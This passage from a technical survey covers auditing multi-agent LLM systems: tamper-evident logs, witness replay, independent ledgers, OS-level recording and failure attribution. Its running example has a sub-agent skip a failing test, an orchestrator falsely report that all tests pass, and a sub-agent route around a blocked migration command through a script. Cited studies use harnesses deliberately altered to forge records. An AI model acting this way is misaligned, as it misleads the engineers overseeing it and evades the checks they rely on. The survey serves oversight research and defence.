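where sₖ is the entry's sequence number, tₖ its type (such as "sent" or "received") and cₖ its content. From time to time, the node also saves a snapshot of its internal state.

For each exchange, the sender logs its message and attaches an authenticator, which is a signed statement of the new fingerprint. The receiver checks the signature, logs the message and returns an acknowledgement with its own authenticator. Each side then holds signed proof that the other has logged the exchange.

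Suppose the test sub-agent honestly reports that 211 tests pass and that it skipped one. Once the orchestrator acknowledges this message, it can't present a log in which the sub-agent reported 212 passes, because that log wouldn't match the fingerprint the orchestrator signed. It also can't invent a message from the sub-agent, because every entry for a received message must include the sender's signature.

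A dishonest node could still keep two logs and show each partner the one that suits it. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a server with 10 units of storage that grants 8 to one client and 5 to another. Each client sees a reasonable reply. To catch this, nodes pass the authenticators they receive on to the sender's witnesses. A witness takes the earliest and latest authenticators it holds for a node and requests every log entry between them. The entries must form a single chain that contains the signed fingerprints from all the other authenticators, which a node with two logs can't produce.

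Next, the witness replays the log. It loads one of the saved snapshots into its own copy of the reference implementation, the program that the node is supposed to run. It then feeds in the recorded inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs. Any difference proves that the node is faulty. Other nodes can repeat the comparison, so they don't have to trust the witness.

If a node doesn't answer, the witness can't tell whether the node is hiding misbehaviour or has a slow connection, so it marks the node as suspected. Until the node answers, it stays suspected and other nodes can refuse to interact with it. A node becomes exposed only when there is proof that it misbehaved, and that status is permanent. A node that is neither suspected nor exposed counts as trusted. Nodes regularly fetch the evidence that witnesses have collected, so all correct nodes eventually reach the same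 verdict.

This arrangement is almost fully independent of the orchestrator, because alterations to the orchestrator's log become visible, a fixed rule assigns its witnesses, and the evidence spreads to every node. For full independence, the engineer would still have to receive the verdicts directly.

### Guarantees and assumptions

Haeberlen and colleagues prove two properties, accuracy and completeness. Accuracy means that no correct node exposes another correct node or suspects it forever. A false suspicion can arise, but it ends when the suspected node answers.

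Completeness means that if a node never acknowledges a message from a correct node, every correct node eventually suspects it permanently. It also means that if a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, even indirectly, every correct node eventually exposes or permanently suspects at least one of the faulty nodes involved. That may be an accomplice rather than the node that started the trouble, because a faulty accomplice may refuse to hand over the evidence and come under suspicion itself. The guarantee sets no deadline, so it wouldn't have stopped the engineer from switching the shop over.

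The proofs depend on six assumptions:

- The program on each node is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
- Messages between correct nodes arrive if the sender repeats them often enough.
- Nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint.
- Each node has one identity with its own signing key, and nobody else can forge its signature.
- Witnesses have a copy of the reference implementation and can start it from a snapshot.
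- Among each node and its witnesses, at least one is correct.

A company that runs all its agents on its own servers could meet most of these assumptions without much trouble. But language models break the assumption of determinism, and whether the one about correct witnesses holds depends on how many witnesses each node has.

### How many witnesses a node needs

A larger network needs more witnesses per node to guarantee that every faulty node has at least one correct witness. If up to 10% of nodes may be faulty, each node needs 10 witnesses in a network of 100 nodes and 100 witnesses in a network of 1,000. The traffic from cross-checking authenticators grows with the square of the number of witnesses per node.

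The requirement falls sharply if the operator accepts a small risk. In the technical report that accompanies the paper, Haeberlen and colleagues derive the necessary number from four quantities:

- N is the number of nodes.
- φ is the largest share of them that may be faulty.
- ψ is the number of witnesses per node.
- P_f is the accepted probability that at least one node somewhere in the network has only faulty witnesses.

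If a randomly chosen witness is faulty with probability φ, then all ψ witnesses of a node are faulty with probability φ^ψ. The probability that this happens to none of the N nodes is (1 − φ^ψ)^N, so the operator needs

1 − (1 − φ^ψ)^N ≤ P_f.

Solving for ψ and rounding up to a whole number gives

ψ = ⌈ln(1 − (1 − P_f)^(1/N)) / ln φ⌉.

With φ = 0.1 and P_f = 0.01, each node needs 4 witnesses in a network of 100 nodes and 5 in a network of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in size adds only about one more. But using 3 witnesses instead of 4 in the network of 100 raises the chance that some node has only faulty witnesses from 1% to about 9.5%.

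The operator can also save traffic by accepting a small probability P_m of missing any given instance of misconduct, so that witnesses forward only some of the authenticators. With 4 witnesses per node, 10% faulty nodes and P_m = 0.01, the technical report's formula implies that each witness forwards about 31% of them, which reduces the average number of transmissions per authenticator from 16 to about 5.

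For the shop's four agents, the witness formula gives 3 witnesses each, so every agent would have to audit all the others. A company of that size would do better to use dedicated machines, which Haeberlen and colleagues recommend where a single organisation oversees the system. The formula also assumes that faults are independent. If the witnesses run the same model, they may share errors, and multiplying φ by itself then underestimates the risk.

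### What PeerReview cost and caught

The PeerReview paper describes adding the system to a network file system, a peer-to-peer email service and a video-streaming system in which viewers pass the stream on to each other. Signatures caused most of the added delay. An empty request to the file server took 78 microseconds on average without PeerReview and 1,624 with it. This was the worst case because the request itself involved almost no work. The test machines also dated from the mid-2000s.

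Auditing added more overhead. With two witnesses per file server, each server replayed the work of two others as well as doing its own, and its capacity fell to about a third. Postponing audits until quiet periods restored almost all of that capacity during short bursts of requests, but delayed detection. In the email service, five witnesses per node raised network traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Each node's log grew by 14.4 megabytes per hour, or less than 125 gigabytes a year.

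The authors estimate that the email service could grow to about 130 nodes on home broadband with the strict guarantee, or to more than 10,000 if operators accepted a one-in-a-million risk for both P_f and P_m.

PeerReview also worked in tests with deliberate faults. It exposed three email nodes the first time they falsely reported not having a stored message. In the streaming system, one viewer passed on data only when its witnesses required it to. That viewer still received most of the video but sent more data than a cooperative viewer.

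As a side effect, replay uncovered several timing bugs in the email software, because these bugs appeared in either the original run or the replay, but rarely in both. The affected nodes were honestly running the agreed program, but their behaviour wasn't repeatable, which matters for language-model agents.

### Why replay fails for language models

The behaviour of a language-model agent is usually not repeatable, because the model produces text one token at a time and the software normally picks each token partly at random. PeerReview handles this kind of randomness by having the node log the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that the witness can use the same seed in the replay.

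That isn't enough here, because the calculations vary. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on how many other requests the server is processing. Usually the differences are too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can decide which one is chosen. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large open model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, although the software always picked the most likely token.

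A single different token can change everything that follows, because the model generates each token from the earlier ones. In the migration, a replay of the test sub-agent might begin with a different command and never reach the edit to the test file. Witnesses can't treat every such difference as proof of a fault, because they would expose honest agents and break the accuracy guarantee. But if they accepted any plausible output, a dishonest agent could claim that almost anything was normal variation.

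Witnesses can avoid the problem by treating the model's replies as inputs. The log then contains every reply, and the witness replays only the harness, an ordinary program that should respond the same way to the same replies. This would show, for example, whether the harness ran exactly the commands the model requested, but not whether the recorded replies came from the model.

### What witnesses can check without replaying the model

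Much of PeerReview works without replay. The signatures, the acknowledgements and the search for double logs don't depend on how an agent arrived at its message. Witnesses could therefore establish that the orchestrator received a report of 211 passing tests and then told the engineer that all tests pass. They would need a person or another model to recognise that the two differently worded messages contradict each other.

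Witnesses can also check the log against fixed rules. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest this in place of replay for systems with a formal specification. One rule for the migration might be that no agent may edit a test file without prior approval. *ATI* contains a small example of such a rule. When a single request read private data from two offices, a possible sign of collusion, the log flagged the request but did not block it.

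Many of the tools agents use are deterministic even though the agents aren't, so a witness with a copy of the shop's code and test data could run the test suite again and see that one of the 212 tests doesn't run. Restoring the original test file and running the suite once more would show that the refund totals don't match. This may well be the most valuable check for the engineer, because it doesn't rely on any agent's account of the tests. However, it requires a snapshot of the files and the database from the right moment, and it doesn't work for actions that can't be repeated harmlessly, such as sending an email.

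### Making model output reproducible

Several research groups are trying to remove the variation at its source. *LLM-42* (2026) describes an approach already adopted by vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, which perform the additions in the same order however many requests the server is handling. The paper's own method lets the server generate text in the usual fast way, then checks the tokens under fixed conditions and goes back to correct any that differ.

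*MarginGate* (2026) found that tokens change mostly where the two leading candidates are nearly tied, so its software rechecks only those steps. This made the output of two open models repeatable while rechecking 18.56% and 15.05% of steps. The method applies only to software that always picks the most likely token.

*Vosti* (2026) sets the strictest requirement, that the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens be identical to the last bit whenever the model, configuration, prompt and random generator state are the same. The researchers built a system to meet this definition and used formal proofs to verify it. They report speeds comparable to standard software on workloads that are mostly text generation.

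With such a system, a witness could in principle replay an agent as in PeerReview. But *Vosti*'s guarantee holds only for a fixed configuration, so the witness would need the same setup as the original server. Karvonen and colleagues expect verifiers will often have to deal with different hardware and software, and they developed a check that tolerates small differences.

In their check, called Token-DiFR, the verifier doesn't generate a new answer. It feeds the original prompt and the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model, using the same random seed as the provider. At each position, it compares the recorded token t* with the token t̂ that the trusted copy would have picked:

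δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*]).

Here ℓ is the score the model gives a token, g is the random number the seed produces for that token, and T is the temperature, which sets how much randomness to allow. δ is zero if the tokens match and small if they differ because of rounding. A large δ suggests that the provider did something else. Because the verifier always continues from the recorded tokens, one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

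More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the researchers' tests. Within 300 tokens, the check detected with almost perfect accuracy whether a provider had secretly used a cheaper, heavily compressed version of the model. Subtle changes were harder to detect. When the provider and verifier used different graphics chips, a slight increase in temperature was hard to distinguish from ordinary noise in one of the two models tested.

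The same check could expose a harness that added a reply the model never gave to an agent's log, because an invented reply would be very unlikely to match the tokens the model generates with that seed. It wouldn't reveal a reply that the harness left out. The verifier also needs a copy of the model, so customers of companies that don't release their models can't run the check.

The alternatives that Karvonen and colleagues discuss are weaker or far slower. A provider can send fingerprints of the model's internal calculations along with the model's answer. These show only that the model could have processed the text, so a provider could write the text itself and compute matching fingerprints afterwards. Zero-knowledge proofs offer the strongest guarantee, because they let a provider prove mathematically that it ran the right calculation without revealing the model. But proving a 2,000-token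 answer from a model that is small by current standards would take about 18 days, after roughly 23 days of preparation.

### Limits that remain with perfect replay

Even if every model were deterministic, PeerReview would miss some kinds of misconduct. Witnesses see only messages that reach correct nodes. If one faulty node sends another a revealing message and neither reports it, nobody can use that message to expose them. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that a fault no correct node can observe has little practical relevance. This argument is less convincing for agents, because they act on files, databases and email accounts as well as on each other. The schema sub-agent could damage the refund column without sending an improper message, unless the database takes part in the protocol as a node.

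Tamper-evident logs also can't show whether information from outside the system was true when it was recorded. The paper's example is a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its log would be complete, properly signed and consistent with the program, and only another station nearby or a satellite image could show that it was wrong. An agent's log has the same weakness wherever it records what a web page contained or what a tool returned.

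PeerReview's most serious limit for language-model agents is that it checks whether conduct follows a rule, but not whether it serves the rule's purpose. It defines a fault as a departure from the program, so conduct that the program allows is never a fault, however harmful. In the paper's example, users of a shared storage service may declare how much space they contribute. If the program accepts zero, PeerReview can't flag users who contribute nothing.

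Replaying a model is an extreme case of this problem, because the model itself is the reference. If the test sub-agent's model tends to skip tests that fail, a perfect replay will skip the refund test again, and the witness will mark the sub-agent as trusted.

Haeberlen and colleagues solve this for the storage service by writing the purpose into the program, for instance by requiring a minimum contribution. Similarly, the shop could require that all 212 tests run and pass, rather than only that the suite finish without failures. A witness could then catch the skipped test from the log alone. It would still miss a sub-agent that leaves the test in place but changes the expected refund total to match the wrong total, until someone adds a rule against that too.

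## A second record written outside the agent's own software

Seals and witnesses both rely on a log that the agent's own software wrote, so both can miss an edit to the shop's test file if the harness never recorded it. *Hearsay* measures how much an auditor can learn from such a log, and what changes when a separate process keeps its own record of the run.

### Gaps in the records of existing frameworks

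The researchers first looked for frameworks whose records an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote them. They examined sixteen, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, but excluded Claude Code because its source code isn't public. None of the sixteen met the standard. Thirteen keep no suitable record, and the other three keep an append-only log that only the framework itself writes. One of these three adds a checksum, which the framework also computes.

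A language model made these judgements by reading the source code, and it had to quote a file and line for each one. A second model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. Human reviewers rechecked only that last verdict and sided with the first model. Two people also rechecked 33 of the audit's judgements about other properties and agreed with 26 (79%). The researchers had set a minimum of 80%, so they make no claims about those properties. The finding about records therefore depends mostly on two models having read the code correctly.

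SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, can produce misleading records without any dishonesty. It accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects them all and returns a message asking for only one. The saved record omits both the rejected calls and the message. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls (9.0%) were missing from the saved records, with gaps in 19 of the runs. Because SWE-agent discards the rejected calls, the gaps hide attempted actions rather than completed ones, but an auditor may need to see those attempts to tell whether an agent had run into a rule. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent.

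The 28 false records that passed their own hash chain came from another harness, aider, which the researchers had modified to falsify its records during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply, and in the other 14 it added a false statement that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed.

### What readers can tell from a single record

The researchers tested what an auditor can learn from a harness's record by running five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreate failures from production incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. Each harness did each task twice using Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs.

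Three models then read the records, and a human panel repeated parts of the work. Along with the record of a run, each reader received the output of the failing test from before the run and the final code changes, both written by the test setup. The models had to quote the passages that supported each answer. A fixed rule traced each quotation to its source and counted it as corroborated unless it came from the agent's own words.

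| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Altered records noticed | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

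The records clearly helped the models name the fault, which they did in at most 17% of runs when they saw only the final code. But all three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Before repeating the test on runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would overrate its evidence by at least 10 points, and it did so by 30. In the migration, an auditor would make a similar mistake by quoting the test sub-agent's "all tests pass" and believing that the test software had confirmed it.

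Even the lower figures are inflated, because the rule also counts tool output that the harness filed. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from text that the harness had not written, all of it from the two supplied files. The readers could therefore establish what the fault was and what the code became, but they had to rely on the harness's records for everything in between.

For the alteration test, the researchers removed, rewrote or added one entry in each of 115 records. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. The detection rates therefore apply to careful forgeries, and readers would presumably notice clumsy ones more often.

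False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 records have been carefully altered. At the measured rates, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about 5 of the altered records and about 51 of the 990 genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would flag 8 or 9 of the altered records, but also more than 400 genuine ones.

Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked whether aider's records were faithful accounts of the run, Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with an omitted reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse, flagging 8 of the 14 records with an omission and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was much better at spotting the invented sentence about the tests, which it flagged in all 14 records. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 11 of those 14, the same number as among the faithful records. But when asked only what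 had happened in the run, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. An auditor who isn't already suspicious may well do the same.

### Where the second writer sits

Every harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so the researchers collected the second record at these two points. All traffic with the model passes through a proxy, a relay program that copies every request and reply. Another program logs every process that starts and every file that changes. In later tests, it also logged exit codes, the numbers programs return when they finish, where zero normally means success.

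Both programs write to the ledger, a database table that allows new rows but not changes to old ones. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest row. Another small program copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, so any later edit to the record file, whether by the harness or by an orchestrator with access to the file, shows up as a difference from the copy.

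The ledger's independence depends on its access controls. In the early runs, the harness inherited the login details for the ledger's database and could have added rows itself, although none of the five did. For the later runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers gave the two sides separate database accounts and confined each harness to a closed network whose only exit was the proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

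Separate database accounts may not be enough if everything runs under one user account on the machine. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested coding agents including Claude Code and Codex CLI and found that under every harness, a process could read secrets in the environment variables of the same user's other processes. A database password stored there would be exposed, so the second writer should run as a different user.

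### Comparing the two accounts

The comparison starts by splitting the harness's record into units. A unit is one message from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool. Let R be the units in the record, L the units in the ledger, and E the units that a harness may legitimately add by itself. With A \ B meaning everything in A that is not in B, the two checks are:

omitted = L \ R

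fabricated or rewritten = R \ (L ∪ E)

The researchers call the first check the query and the second the reverse check. A rewritten unit often shows up in both, because the original is missing from the record and the new version is missing from the ledger. Each unit in the record must match text within a single ledger row, apart from spacing and formatting, so a harness can't assemble a false statement from pieces of two genuine ones.

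The exemptions in E are easy to get wrong. Aider, for example, prints an error message when the model's edit has the wrong format, then sends it to the model in the next prompt. In the record, the message looks like a reply from the model. The researchers' first draft exempted any passage containing the wording of these error messages, but a dishonest harness could have hidden a false entry by including that wording. The final rule exempts a passage only if it passed through the proxy on its way from the harness to the model. All seven exemptions depend on where a unit appears and how it got there, not on its meaning.

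Each record format needs its own splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines of code, and the rest of the mechanism takes about 230 lines. That is little work for one harness, but somebody has to update the rules as the formats change.

In the migration, suppose that the harness drops the edit to the test file from its record of the test sub-agent's run and misstates the second test result. The comparison would look like this:

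| Event | Ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test run | 211 pass, refund test fails | 211 pass, refund test fails | Match |
| Model requests the edit | Request to skip the refund test | No entry | Omission |
| Second test run | 211 pass, 1 skipped | 212 pass | Rewrite |
| Final message | "All tests pass" | "All tests pass" | Match |

The ledger also contains the change to the test file itself. The automatic comparison doesn't use that entry, because harness records have no equivalent, but an auditor can look it up.

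The method can't detect the sub-agent's false claim in the last row, because the model really made that claim and the two accounts agree. It would also miss a case where the sub-agent honestly reports the skipped test but the orchestrator tells the engineer that all tests pass. An accurate harness would record both messages, so the two accounts would again agree. A second writer gives the auditor good reason to believe the record is complete and genuine, but someone still has to compare the orchestrator's report with it.

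### How many alterations the comparison found

The researchers tested the two checks under increasingly realistic conditions. The last column counts alarms from the reverse check on unaltered records.

| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider runs with false entries written during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, with the original record available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
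| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, each record read alone | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 at first, 1 of 115 with added exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

On the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the checks found all 28 rewritten entries, 43 of 44 omissions and 38 of 43 fabrications. The false alarms are harder to interpret because the researchers added exemptions after seeing the records. With only the exemptions named in advance, the reverse check flagged 37 of 115 genuine records, or 32%. Most of these alarms occurred because the harness had never sent the final tool output of a run back to the model, which is harmless. The researchers had at first exempted such outputs for only one harness, and extending the exemption to two more reduced the number of false alarms to 1.

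The GPT-5.5 runs are the better test because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before any of these records existed. The reverse check raised no false alarms on 84 records, although with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%. The rules were strict enough to detect mismatches, since all 199 genuine records triggered an alarm when the researchers compared each one with the ledger of a different task. A company that adopts the method for a new harness should probably expect a false-alarm rate near the earlier 32% until it has adjusted the exemptions.

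The query also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, all correctly, because they were SWE-agent records with missing tool calls. This may be the strongest evidence for the method, because nobody had planted the fault. On cline, however, the query flagged 6 of 28 records only because the harness shortens long files when it stores them.

The total for the other two harnesses is 52 of 56, but it would be 47 of 56 by the registered method. The researchers' registered scoring program couldn't properly read opencode's exported database and credited only 3 of 8 omissions. After they decoded the export, the count was 8 of 8.

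The researchers also gave a model the rules and had it try to get false entries past the checks. It found one gap, which they closed.

A harness that gives false results to the model as well as the auditor is harder to detect. The researchers modified mini-SWE-agent so that it changed the output of a failing test to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the ledger also contained the false result as part of the model traffic. But the test program's exit code still indicated a failure, and a check of exit codes caught all 11 runs with altered output and raised no alarms on 14 normal runs. This check wouldn't catch the shop's skipped test, because test software normally reports success when it skips a test. The auditor would have to rely on the logged change to the test file instead.

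The ledger takes up 1.08 times as much space as the records it checks if it keeps only one copy of each record. The researchers' ledger took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step and the ledger kept every version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

### What the results don't cover

The method assumes that the operator, who runs the machine and the ledger, is honest. An operator with full database rights can remove the protection against changes and rewrite the rows. To detect this, the researchers compare the ledger with the model provider's own copies of the traffic, which the operator can't change. For the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, they retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one was identical to the ledger's. For the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of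 the calls, though these all matched too.

The reverse check can miss alterations to a run's final tool outputs. The ledger records a tool's output only when the harness passes it back to the model, and a run may end before that happens, leaving the exit code as the only evidence. One of the two alterations that the checks missed in the 84-run test was of this kind, and it made the record list a failed test as passed.

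All fourteen tasks were also programming jobs with a seven-minute limit, and a single group of researchers operated the whole system. Longer runs could produce many more legitimate differences between the two accounts, because a harness may summarise old text or restart after a crash.

### Extra recording points for layered systems

*Hearsay* describes no run with sub-agents, and two of its five harnesses, aider and mini-SWE-agent, can't start any. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, found that aider works with a single agent by design and that mini-SWE-agent can't coordinate several. Applying *Hearsay*'s results to layered systems is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one for each agent taken separately, because a sub-agent also has to call a model and act on a computer. But nobody has shown that the comparison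 works for the hand-offs between agents, where much of the information gets lost.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports that in Claude Code, the prompt an orchestrator writes to start a sub-agent arrives in the place reserved for the user. The ledger would have to record who wrote the prompt, or an auditor could mistake the orchestrator's instruction for the engineer's. The reverse check in *Hearsay* doesn't read prompts, because in a single-agent system no second party has seen them being written.

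In a layered system, the sub-agent's prompt passes through the proxy twice, first in the orchestrator's reply and then in the sub-agent's first request. An auditor could compare the two texts without using the harness's record. The sub-agent's final message should also match the result the orchestrator receives, and the orchestrator's final message should match what the engineer sees. An auditor can't check this last step from the proxy's record alone, so the engineer's side would need its own record of the message.

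In the migration, this makes seven hand-offs to compare: three prompts, three results and one final report. Shah and Kathrotia's proposed delegation record would contain some of the same texts, but the harness would write it. Some differences between the texts would be legitimate. For example, *Ring-0 by Default* describes how harnesses add a label to a sub-agent's report to name the sender. The comparisons would need their own exemptions for such differences, and their false-alarm rate is unknown.

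The ledger must also keep the traffic of parallel sub-agents separate. Suppose the schema sub-agent truthfully writes "all checks pass", and the harness inserts the same sentence into the test sub-agent's record. If the ledger mixes the two agents' traffic, the genuine sentence will make the false one look genuine. A label supplied by the harness would be weak protection, because the harness could attach the wrong one. Running each sub-agent in its own closed network, with its own connection to the proxy, would be safer. The blind spot for final tool outputs also grows, because the orchestrator and the three sub-agents could each end with an output that never reaches a model.

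When another company runs a sub-agent, the shop can record the request it sent and the answer it received. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) describes a way to preserve such exchanges as evidence, including which remote agents the system considered and which one it chose. These records don't show what the remote agent did in between, so the other company would need to keep its own second record, written outside the agent's software.

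Finally, the auditor has to know that every sub-agent used the proxy. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which proposes signed evidence about agents' work, notes that each method of attaching a recorder "sees only the calls that reach it". If the orchestrator can start a sub-agent by another route, the sub-agent's absence from the ledger doesn't prove that it never ran. The closed network in *Hearsay* solves this problem for agents on the operator's own machines.

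### Recording at the operating system, the service or the model provider

The operating system can record what a harness does without any change to the harness's code. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. It reads model traffic before encryption and after decryption, and follows the processes that the agent starts. It links an action to a model's reply by tracing the process back to the agent, checking whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and looking for the same file names or commands in both. It slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average.

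Zheng and colleagues also monitored a team of six Claude Code sub-agents. The tool recorded 3,153 events after combining related ones, and the record showed that some sub-agents were waiting for files that others had locked. The case study shows that the approach can handle a layered system, but it doesn't measure how often the tool linked an action to the right sub-agent.

A record written outside the agent's own software can contradict the harness's record. *Ring-0 by Default* found that in all five of its test runs, Claude Code's command for stopping a task reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. An auditor with only the harness's record would conclude that the work had ended.

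Tracing processes back to the agent fails when an action happens later. In the migration, the copy sub-agent might schedule a clean-up job that deletes the backup overnight. The system's scheduler would start that job, hours after the agent had finished. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching a label to each model interaction and passing it to the files and network connections the agent touches. When another process opens a labelled file, it inherits the label. In two staged attacks, one delayed and one spread across two sessions, the labels led back to the model interaction responsible. The average slowdown was between 4.5% and 8.0%, depending on the task. Bao and colleagues say they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or go missing.

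The service that an agent acts on can also keep a record, as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) adds a way to deliver this record to the agent's owner without involving the agent or its operator. The service signs a receipt for each request, encrypts it so that only the owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The receipt contains the type of action, the time, whether it succeeded, and fingerprints of the input and output.

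The receipt identifies the agent by the access token it presented, so if the orchestrator and sub-agents in a layered system share a token, the receipts don't show which of them acted. Figuera doesn't discuss this drawback, but does acknowledge that an action involving no outside service leaves no receipt, that services could collude with the operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

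| Place of recording | What it captures | Whom the auditor must trust | What it could miss in the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Processes, files and connections, and model traffic with some tools | Whoever administers the machine | What the database did with the schema sub-agent's script |
| Service acted on | Requests that reach the service | Whoever runs the service | The edit to the local test file |
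| Model provider | Requests to its models and their replies | The provider | Whether the requested actions took place |

The shop could combine these records to cover the whole migration, since the operating system would log the edit to the test file and the database would log the change to the refund column. That may be enough for the engineer, who wants to check the orchestrator. But the shop runs both the machine and the database, so a customer disputing a refund would still have to trust the shop. Only the model provider's copy is outside the shop's control. It can show that the test sub-agent asked to skip the refund test, but not that the test file changed.

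## Finding the responsible sub-agent from the logs

Even with a complete and genuine record, an auditor has to work out which agent caused a failure and at which step, a task researchers call failure attribution. In the migration, that means reading the traces of an orchestrator and three sub-agents, and some real runs have more than a hundred steps. Several groups are trying to automate failure attribution with language models.

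### The decisive error

Most of this research looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, define it formally. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. For a failed run τ, let τ̃ₜ be an imagined run that is identical up to step t, where the agent acts correctly instead, and that continues from there. The decisive error is then at step

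t* = min { t : Z(τ̃ₜ) = 0 },

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

Suppose the shop's migration counts as a failure because the shop went live with wrong refund totals. Several steps could then qualify:

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting it have saved the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schema sub-agent | Tries to change the refund column to whole numbers, but the migration tool blocks the command | Yes, if it had kept exact decimals |
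| 2 | Schema sub-agent | Makes the same change through a script | Yes |
| 3 | Copy sub-agent | Moves the records | No, it made no mistake |
| 4 | Test sub-agent | Skips the failing refund test | Yes, if it had reported the failure and the engineer had waited |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Reports that all tests pass | Yes, if it had opened the test file |

The failure first appears in the test sub-agent's trace, and the orchestrator passes the false claim to the engineer, but neither agent damaged the refund column. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls the visible mismatch at the end of a run the final failure symptom and warns that it may be only a consequence of an earlier error.

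Under the formal definition, the decisive error is step 1, even though the blocked command changed nothing. Many people would choose step 2 because the damage happened there. Either way, the schema sub-agent is responsible. But if the orchestrator's prompt had asked for whole numbers, the orchestrator would have made the decisive error.

Choosing the earliest step is a convention. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent was explicitly responsible for catching a mistake and missed it, the paper assigns the failure to that agent. In the migration, this would shift the blame to the test sub-agent, or to the orchestrator if its instructions required it to verify the tests. Both conventions are defensible, so two auditors can read the same log correctly and still blame different agents.

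Both definitions also assume that only one agent acts at a time. When sub-agents work in parallel, an earlier step in the log may have had no influence on a later one.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the task in 2025 with Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which human experts labelled the responsible agent and step. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled the team of agents automatically, and these runs average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, and average 51.6 steps.

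One study tested three ways of using a language model to find the error in a log. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops when it finds the error. In binary search, the model repeatedly decides which half of the remaining log contains the error. The best of the three found the right step in only 14.2% of cases.

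Wang and colleagues list scores for each part of the benchmark. These are the results when the model doesn't know the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| Step by step | 28.3% | 17.8% | 34.3% | 6.9% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

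On the short runs, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step. The all-at-once method was much better at naming the agent, but this is easier because an agent usually acts several times in a run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. In the migration, a model that flagged a harmless table definition by the schema sub-agent would be scored as naming the right agent even though it had missed the refund column.

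### What full traces add

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote, but not the prompts and other context they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that without these inputs, reliable attribution is impossible in at least 21% of the runs. In the migration, a log without inputs would show the schema sub-agent's script but not whether the orchestrator had asked for whole numbers.

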